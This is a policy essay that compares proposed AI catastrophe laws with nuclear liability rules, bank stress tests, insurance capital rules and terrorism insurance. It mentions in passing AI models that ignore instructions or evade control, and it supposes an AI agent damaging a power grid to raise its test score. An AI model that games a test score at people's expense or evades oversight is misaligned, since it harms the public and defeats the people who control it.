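At first the federal government owned every American reactor and bore the risk of an accident. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors but made them responsible for damage from the nuclear material they used. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes the companies' reaction. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's nuclear business, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. He wanted companies to buy what insurance they could and the government to cover losses above that. Representative Chet Holifield complained in 1955 that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

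Ten insurance executives studied the files of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. They reported that the potential for catastrophe, "although remote", was more serious than anything known in industry. By October 1955 they thought insurers could offer about $25 million of liability coverage per plant. Some companies were willing to start without a government guarantee. Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, said his company would go ahead because its reactor would pose no risk for three or four years, and he expected insurers to find a solution by then.

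General Electric's director of research described the event that worried manufacturers as an "extremely improbable but not entirely negligible accident". He worked for a company that sold reactors and had no wish to stop them. The industry may have talked about catastrophe to make taxpayers bear its costs, but that would still be a reason other than fear to ask for catastrophe laws.

### A worst case without a known probability

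While Congress was considering the bill, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its report number. According to the AEC's abstract, the study assumed a reactor in a typical location with 500 megawatts of thermal power, about a sixth that of a large modern reactor. In the worst case, the reactor lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed.

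The study estimated that this accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion in property damage, or more than $80 billion in today's money. The deaths alone are 68 times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor each year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The agency admitted that nobody "knows now or will ever know" the exact probability, but Congress still passed the law.

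Critics of the AI bills can cite the public reaction to WASH-740 as a warning. Time magazine later wrote that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. The AEC updated it in 1965 for larger reactors, and the estimates rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The agency didn't release the update until 1973. A worst-case estimate with no probability attached is easy to misuse, and hiding it makes the public more suspicious. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't require developers to estimate casualties.

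### How the insurance and the liability cap work

In 1957 Congress combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total. The cap was therefore 8 percent of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. Power companies have since taken over the government's share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975):

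1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may still not be enough, the owners pay up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

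The total available for one accident is a little over $16 billion. Above that, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress must decide whether to help the victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify where the additional money would come from. The law also limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full contributions could take more than six years.

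No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fukushima shows that an accident could exceed all three layers, since the plant's operator has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, roughly four times the American cap. Congress has nevertheless extended the system to December 31, 2065.

U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* describes Price-Anderson as an exchange in which reactor owners accept liability and give up most of their legal defenses in return for a limit on what they have to pay. The Illinois proposal to shield AI developers from liability has no shared pool to compensate victims, as Price-Anderson does. Price-Anderson's cap weakens a company's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, but the pool partly makes up for this because every owner could lose money if another is careless.

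The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up the plant after an accident. It added this rule after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because it feared owners couldn't afford the cleanup. The amount is almost the same as SB 53's damage threshold, and owners buy the coverage as a routine business expense.

### The "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"

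Reactor owners give up their defenses only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The numerical thresholds for that are low, though the phrase sounds at least as dramatic as "catastrophic risk". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, an event has to meet two criteria.

The first is a substantial release of radioactive material or substantial radiation outside the site. The NRC can find that this has occurred if someone off the site might receive a dose above a set level, such as 20 rems to the whole body or 30 to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 a year.) It can also find this if the accident contaminates at least 100 square meters of off-site land above set levels.

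The second criterion is substantial damage to people or property outside the site, which the table compares with SB 53's definition.

| | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Five or more dead or in hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | $5 million in total, $2.5 million to one person, or $5,000 each to 50 people if the total is at least $1 million | More than $1 billion |
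| Further condition | Substantial release or radiation off the site | Weapons help, unsupervised crime or evading control |
| What counts as one event | "One or more related happenings" | "A single incident", undefined |
| Main effect | Victims can win compensation more easily | Developers must plan for the danger |

SB 53's casualty figure is about ten times higher than the nuclear one, and its damage figure is 200 times higher. The AEC set the nuclear amounts in 1968, when $5 million was worth almost $50 million in today's money, so after adjusting for inflation, SB 53's damage figure is about 20 times the original nuclear one. The regulation in force in August 2026 still has the 1968 amounts, so inflation has made its damage test much easier to meet, and it will do the same to SB 53's.

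The comparison has limits, since the nuclear figures are used to help people who have already suffered harm, while SB 53's define which future disasters companies must plan for. The nuclear regulation also states that its radiation levels are "solely for the purposes of administration" and don't mark a point at which injury becomes likely. Drafters of AI laws could borrow its phrase about related happenings to help courts decide what counts as a single incident.

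### Why Three Mile Island didn't qualify

After the declaration, victims no longer have to prove that anyone was negligent, and they get more time to sue. The owner can't argue that a victim contributed to the injury. Victims still have to prove that they suffered a loss, how large it was and that the accident caused it.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was the first real test of the rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 5–0 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. In its written decision (Federal Register, 1980), the Commission conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", since it wrecked the reactor, led people to evacuate and alarmed the country. But the radiation levels outside the plant were too low to qualify. The highest dose any actual person received was probably around 75 millirems, less than 0.5% of the 20-rem level.

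NRC staff used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In one calculation, they assumed that a person always moved to the spot with the most radiation, and even that dose fell short of the criterion. Lawyers for local residents argued that a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site throughout the 43 days of iodine releases would receive a thyroid dose that met the criterion. The commissioners refused to base a decision on such an unrealistic scenario. A judge who had to decide whether an AI risk was "foreseeable" could likewise accept cautious assumptions but reject ones that nobody would expect to come true.

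The commissioners made no finding on the second criterion because they couldn't readily estimate losses such as lower house prices and mental suffering. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, 14 times the $5 million threshold in the damage test. Financial losses alone therefore weren't enough to qualify, just as they aren't under SB 53.

The result left many people dissatisfied, and the commissioners themselves thought the criteria needed review. The advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned for new criteria in 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed three alternatives in 1985. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) rejected all three and kept the 1968 rule. Power companies had objected that lower radiation levels would apply the waiver to events close to normal operation. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government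 Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) sarcastically suggested that people near the plant who were fighting cancer would take comfort from the decision. As with Anthropic's draft bill, critics who wanted more protection thought the threshold was too high.

### How reactor regulation put numbers on probability

Congress had no usable estimate of the probability of a reactor accident in 1957, but engineers later developed a way to make one, called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and the safety systems that would then have to fail. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the core will overheat this way about once in a million years. The hard part is finding failures that aren't independent, such as a flood that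 breaks the pipe and also disables the pumps.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, was the first full attempt to estimate the probability and consequences of accidents at American nuclear plants. It concluded that other kinds of accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plant accidents to kill large numbers of people. Independent reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. That accident made the method more credible, however, because small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed to it, and the study had identified both as important dangers. The NRC now calls the method one of its most powerful tools.

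In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or about one in two million a year. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer shouldn't exceed 0.1 percent of the ordinary risk, or about one in 500,000 a year.

Because these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses a simpler measure, core damage frequency, which is how often a reactor's fuel is expected to overheat and be severely damaged. Its benchmark is once in 10,000 years for each reactor. At that rate, the 94 reactors licensed today would have about one such accident a century. Most would probably do little harm outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island. The safety goals guide the NRC's decisions about rules and plant changes, but a plant's owner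 doesn't break the law by missing them.

The nuclear goals set acceptable probabilities without specifying how many deaths make an accident catastrophic, while the AI bills do the opposite. AI developers can't simply copy the nuclear method. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and can study a reactor's fixed design part by part, but nobody has comparable failure rates for a frontier model. Still, the nuclear history shows that a legislature can act before such figures exist.

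One nuclear rule requires reactor owners to prepare for an accident regardless of its probability. A reactor's "design basis" is the set of accidents that its builders must design it to withstand. In 2019, after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC adopted a rule on events beyond that set, 10 CFR 50.155. Owners must have plans and equipment, such as portable pumps and generators, to keep the fuel cool if the plant loses all its alternating-current power, whatever the cause. The closest idea in the AI bills is SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. This requirement is useful whether the danger comes from a thief, a software fault or a model that ignores instructions.

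The commissioners also voted 3–2 to remove from the 2019 rule a draft requirement that plants prepare for newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards. The majority thought the NRC could deal with those hazards plant by plant.

### Whether safety rules stifled nuclear power

Critics of the AI bills can also accept that Congress meant well with nuclear law but argue that rules about improbable accidents made nuclear power too expensive. The physicist Bernard Cohen made this case in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He wrote that new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a typical plant by 41 percent and the piping by 50 percent. He estimated that changing regulations, apart from inflation, quadrupled the cost of a plant. Builders often had to redo finished work because the rules changed during construction.

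The delay may also have caused deaths. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If safety rules kept utilities burning coal, the pollution caused deaths that do not appear in accident reports. The same argument applies to an AI law that delays a new medicine.

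President Trump endorsed this view in May 2025 when he signed Executive Order 14300, accusing the NRC of protecting Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the cost. The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), the NRC has since issued new regulations and proposed others for advanced reactors. Congress's audit office reports that the NRC has also capped the fees it charges for its services, as the order required (GAO, 2026).

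Studies of reactor costs support only part of the critics' argument. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of the increase in American plants' construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of those costs may result from regulation, since inspectors and paperwork need supervision. The cost of containment buildings, which protect the public from rare accidents, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, and workers' falling productivity was another cause.

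Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea. South Korean reactors also have containment buildings and emergency cooling, so protection against rare accidents doesn't have to make each new plant more expensive. The comparison isn't exact, because one state-controlled utility in South Korea built similar plants repeatedly. But that difference suggests stable designs and experienced builders matter a great deal.

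Market prices also matter. The Congressional Research Service reports that companies had announced up to 30 new American reactors by late 2008, then put most on hold as natural gas became cheaper and future limits on carbon emissions looked uncertain. Thirteen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, seven because they couldn't compete in their regional electricity markets. It seems that safety regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially in the 1970s, but wasn't the only reason companies stopped building them.

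The Price-Anderson Act helped nuclear companies get insurance and limited their liability, and the premiums it requires are low. It is therefore a poor example of a law that stifled the industry. The expensive rules were those on reactor construction and licensing.

### Licensing a reactor and publishing a safety framework

A company needs the government's permission to build or operate a nuclear plant, but SB 53 doesn't require permission to build or operate a frontier AI model. TerraPower, for example, received a construction permit for its Wyoming reactor in March 2026 but still needs a license to operate it.

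A dispute from the 1950s shows how much a licensing system can add. The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within commuting distance of millions of people. In 1956, safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said that not enough was known to guarantee the reactor's safety. The AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway, and labor unions challenged it. As Mazuzan and Walker recount, a federal appeals court declared the permit illegal in 1960, holding that no reactor should expose so many people to a possible disaster without "compelling reasons", even if the probability was low. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no dangerous release followed.

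The case took five years, although construction continued. The unions could sue because the project needed a permit, but under SB 53 there is no permit to challenge. Delay can also cost a reactor owner far more than writing and publishing a safety framework could cost an AI developer. If a company has borrowed $10 billion at 8 percent interest to build a plant, every year without a license adds about $800 million in interest.

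The comparison fits the FRONTIER Act better. A model may lose much of its value during a suspension as competitors release better ones. But a developer wouldn't need a license to release a model. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was also closer to reactor regulation than SB 53 is, though developers would have first judged the risk themselves.

Critics can still worry that a mild law will gain requirements over time. The 1957 Price-Anderson legislation made public hearings compulsory for reactor licenses and gave the AEC's safety advisers a formal legal role, in addition to creating the insurance system. Regulators added many more requirements over the next two decades. AI disclosure laws could develop in the same way, particularly after a frightening accident. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving an AI law an expiry date, as Congress did with the original Price-Anderson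 liability system, which was due to end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

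## Comparison with financial and terrorism insurance law

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a severe recession and calculates whether the country's largest banks would survive it. In the 2026 version, unemployment climbs to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property loses nearly 40 percent of its value. The Fed calls this scenario "severely adverse" but doesn't predict that it will happen or state how likely it is. The result normally helps determine how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders do.

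### Stress tests for large banks

Congress made these tests a regular requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The Act requires the Fed to supervise large banks more strictly so that their failure doesn't threaten "the financial stability of the United States". Each large bank must also write a resolution plan, often called a living will, explaining how officials could wind it up if it collapsed.

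Dodd-Frank has a coverage threshold but no dollar threshold for harm. Its stricter rules originally applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the figure to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Regional banks had argued that they were too small to endanger the financial system, and Congress could accept that argument without deciding whether another financial crisis was likely.

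Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. Regulators thought the failure dangerous enough to guarantee all the bank's deposits, and in its own review, the Fed partly blamed its lighter rules for banks of that size. This supports Newsom's objection that a law based on size can miss a dangerous company below the threshold.

The Fed's stress test, which uses a hypothetical recession, costs banks far more than SB 53 is likely to cost an AI developer. Suppose a bank has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans and investments more heavily. If the recession would reduce the bank's capital by 3 percent of that total, the bank needs $15 billion in capital to cover the loss. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks but not to set aside money for them.

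Bankers have fought the tests, mostly over how the Fed runs them. Banking groups sued in December 2024 because the Fed set its scenarios and models without public comment. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on both every year and to average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The scenario would have been hard to dismiss as science fiction, since American unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009.

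### Rules that set a probability

Unlike the AI bills, European insurance law specifies how unlikely a disaster must be before a company may ignore it. Under the European Union's Solvency II directive, in force since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to meet its obligations over the next year with a probability of at least 99.5 percent. A loss big enough to bankrupt it ("ruin" in the directive) should therefore occur no more than once in 200 years.

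Insurers can use a standard formula that turns this probability into specific disasters. For fire, an insurer finds the circle with a radius of 200 meters that contains its most valuable group of insured buildings and assumes that all of them are destroyed. For life insurance, it assumes that 1.5 more people than usual die out of every 1,000 it insures. An insurer that covers a million people for €100,000 each would calculate:

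1,000,000 × 0.0015 × €100,000 = €150 million.

That is roughly the capital it needs for this risk before it subtracts existing reserves and allows for other risks. Across the European Union, the same death rate would mean about 675,000 additional deaths, or 13,500 times SB 53's casualty figure. European officials chose this assumption before Covid-19, which caused more than half a million excess deaths in 2020. Insurers can follow the rule without holding any view on human extinction.

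Bank rules once used an even lower probability. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, let large banks use their own models for "operational risk", which covers fraud, failed computer systems and cyberattacks. Banks had to use these models to estimate the size of a loss expected only once in 1,000 years, but they needed only five years of their own loss records. A bank had about a 1-in-200 chance of having seen such a loss in that time, so it had to rely on other banks' losses and on scenarios devised by its experts. In 2017 the Committee replaced the models with a simpler formula, partly because banks' methods varied so much that nobody could compare the results.

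The probability cut-off in a rule can determine whether a company must hold any capital against a disaster. Suppose an AI developer has a 0.3 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion for a disaster and faces no other losses. A one-in-200-year rule would require no capital, because 0.3 percent is below its 0.5 percent cut-off, while a one-in-1,000-year rule, with a cut-off of 0.1 percent, would require the full $1 billion.

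Rules of this kind also take no account of how large the excluded losses are. If the developer had a 0.3 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the one-in-200-year rule would still require nothing. The AI bills set no minimum probability. Legislators could add one, but it would be hard to tell whether a model met it. The Basel Committee gave up its models for cyberattacks and fraud even though banks had far more data on those than anyone has on frontier models.

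### MetLife's challenge to the Financial Stability Oversight Council

A court has already reviewed a decision by officials to act on a possible disaster without estimating its likelihood. Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators that can "designate" a financial company other than a bank for supervision by the Fed if serious financial distress at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014 by a vote of 9–1, after 12 meetings with the company and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. It had designated four such companies, and only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

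In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), the federal judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation as arbitrary. She gave three reasons.

1. *The likelihood of distress.* The Council's guidance from 2012 had divided its analysis into two parts. Three factors, such as the company's size, measured how much damage its distress could do. Three others, such as its debt, measured how vulnerable it was to distress in the first place. When it designated MetLife, the Council used all six factors to assess damage and refused to consider how likely distress was. It also insisted that it hadn't changed its approach. An agency may change a policy, but it has to admit the change and explain it.
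2. *The size of the damage.* The guidance had promised to ask whether the company's distress would be severe enough to do "significant damage on the broader economy". The Council instead added up what others stood to lose. It wrote, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion in MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", but it never estimated those losses. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion in collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if MetLife didn't pay. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".
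3. *The cost.* The Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which the company put at billions of dollars. Dodd-Frank lists factors for the Council to weigh, ending with any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that a law on "appropriate and necessary" regulation required an agency to consider cost. Collyer applied similar reasoning, and added that heavy costs could themselves make MetLife more vulnerable to distress.

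On the last point, the Council replied that nobody could know the costs yet because the Fed hadn't written the rules for designated insurers. Collyer rejected this because the Council had declared cost irrelevant rather than postponing the question.

Collyer held that the Council had promised to consider vulnerability and then broken that promise. She didn't hold that Dodd-Frank itself requires regulators to estimate how likely a company is to fail, so this part of the ruling offers limited support for a probability test. Her ruling on cost is broader because it rests on the wording of the Act.

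The government appealed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) argued that Congress had allowed for the uncertainty of financial crises, and that the guidance had never committed the Council to assess the likelihood of distress. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) filed a supporting brief defending the Council's decision to consider the effects of distress at MetLife and not its probability. The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the dispute. By the end of that year the Council had also released the other three companies.

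### How the Council's guidance changed

In 2019 the Council adopted guidance that required an estimate of how likely a company was to fall into distress and a comparison of costs and benefits. It removed both requirements in 2023. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) explains that the Council now proposes to restore them. The proposal, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would also make the Council look at risky activities across the financial system before singling out a company.

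Under the proposal, the Council could designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, according to the U.S. Treasury. The company would also get a chance to avoid designation, called an "off-ramp". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the Council would for the first time consider "impediments to economic growth" when it looks for threats to financial stability. Comments were due by May 14, and the Council was still working on a final version in mid-July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

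Without a test of how likely a company is to fail, officials could designate almost any huge company, because the collapse of any of them would do damage, but with such a test they may overlook a company that looks safe until shortly before it fails. The Financial Stability Oversight Council told MetLife that a likelihood test would set "an unduly high and falsely precise threshold", an argument similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of extinction.

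### What the ruling implies for the AI bills

The MetLife case suggests that a law can name a disaster without specifying its probability, provided that officials follow their own stated tests and explain how the disaster would happen. Dodd-Frank requires only that a company's distress "could" threaten the economy. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are stricter because they require a "foreseeable and material" risk.

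SB 53 gives officials no power like the Council's, so the ruling matters mainly for the FRONTIER Act. A court could overturn a final order suspending a model if it was arbitrary. If the commerce secretary showed that a model scored 100 percent on a hacking test and that thousands of companies run software it could attack, that evidence would resemble the Council's list of exposures under Collyer's reasoning. The secretary would also have to explain how an attack might injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, and why existing defenses wouldn't prevent it.

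The harm threshold would help the developer here and may be one of its better protections, though some critics attack the number as alarmist. A judge can ask whether the evidence plausibly leads to 51 casualties, whereas "significant damage on the broader economy" is vague. If Congress removed the number and left only the word "catastrophic", officials would have more freedom to suspend models.

A suspended developer would have a weaker case on cost. Collyer relied on the word "appropriate" in Dodd-Frank's list of factors, and the FRONTIER Act's suspension clause doesn't mention a model's benefits. Congress could settle the matter by requiring the secretary to weigh those benefits. Courts have become less willing to defer to agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what unclear laws mean, so the secretary couldn't count on a court to accept a very broad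 reading of "imminent".

### Terrorism insurance

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is the closest financial precedent for a harm threshold in dollars. Terrorism insurance nearly disappeared after the September 11, 2001 attacks (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate than that of hurricanes because terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defenses. Congress responded by requiring commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and promising that the government would share very large losses. Customers don't have to buy the cover (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

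The law sets its thresholds in insured losses.

| Insured losses | What the threshold does | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 million from one act | The treasury secretary can certify the act as terrorism | One 200th |
| More than $200 million in a year from certified acts | Federal payments can begin | One fifth |
| $100 billion in a year | Insurers and the government owe nothing beyond this | 100 times |

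An attack with $1 billion in insured losses would therefore be well within the program's range. Suppose one insurer had insured the entire loss and had collected $2 billion in the relevant premiums the year before. Its deductible would be 20 percent of those premiums, or $400 million. The government would pay 80 percent of the remaining $600 million, or $480 million, and the insurer would pay the other $120 million.

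The amounts cover slightly different losses from the AI bills' $1 billion. Insured losses can include income a business loses while closed, which SB 53 probably doesn't count, but they exclude uninsured damage. The terrorism law also has no casualty threshold. The Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, and the Treasury never certified it. SB 53's two-part threshold is better suited to attacks that hurt many people and destroy little property.

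To qualify, an act must also be part of an effort to intimidate the American public or coerce the government. The Treasury could therefore certify an attack if extremists used a frontier model to damage a power grid, but it almost certainly couldn't certify the incident if an AI agent did the same damage to improve its score on a test.

The program has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). Congress has nevertheless renewed it four times, most recently in 2019. Like the companies behind the nuclear insurance law, the industry wants the program, and builders need the cover to get loans. When the program briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already prepared removed terrorism cover from policies without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group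 of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Crapo).

The current program expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373–15 on June 29, 2026 to extend it through 2034. Its bill would also double the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The Senate passed a seven-year extension by unanimous consent on September 28, but the two bills differ on key thresholds, according to Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026). If the chambers don't agree on one text before this Congress ends in January, the next Congress will have to start again and will have almost a year before the program expires.

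Officials apply the terrorism thresholds to an attack that has already happened, so they do not have to predict anything. The law is therefore good evidence that $1 billion is an ordinary amount for a catastrophe law, but weaker evidence that officials should be able to suspend a product over a disaster they only expect.

### Where finance and AI differ

Financial regulators know far more about how banks fail than AI regulators know about how AI could cause a catastrophe. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2015, leaving records of bad loans, withdrawals and losses. Supervisors have also worked with large banks for decades and can inspect their books. An assessor licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have no comparable records of AI catastrophes to learn from.

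Critics can also argue that banks get deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the Fed in return for strict supervision, while AI developers have no similar guarantee. This is a good objection to copying the heavier parts of bank regulation, such as capital requirements, but a weaker objection to requiring developers to publish a safety plan.

Long records didn't protect financial companies in 2008. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price moves followed the usual bell curve, even one such day would be extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. That same month, an executive at the insurer AIG told investors that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar on certain contracts that insured other companies' debts. In September 2008,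 AIG needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve, largely because of those contracts.

These failures explain why regulators now ask what a disaster would do as well as how likely it is. But stress scenarios can also miss important risks. The Fed's severely adverse scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, and in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed because rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank wasn't part of that test, but passing it would have revealed little about its exposure to rising rates.
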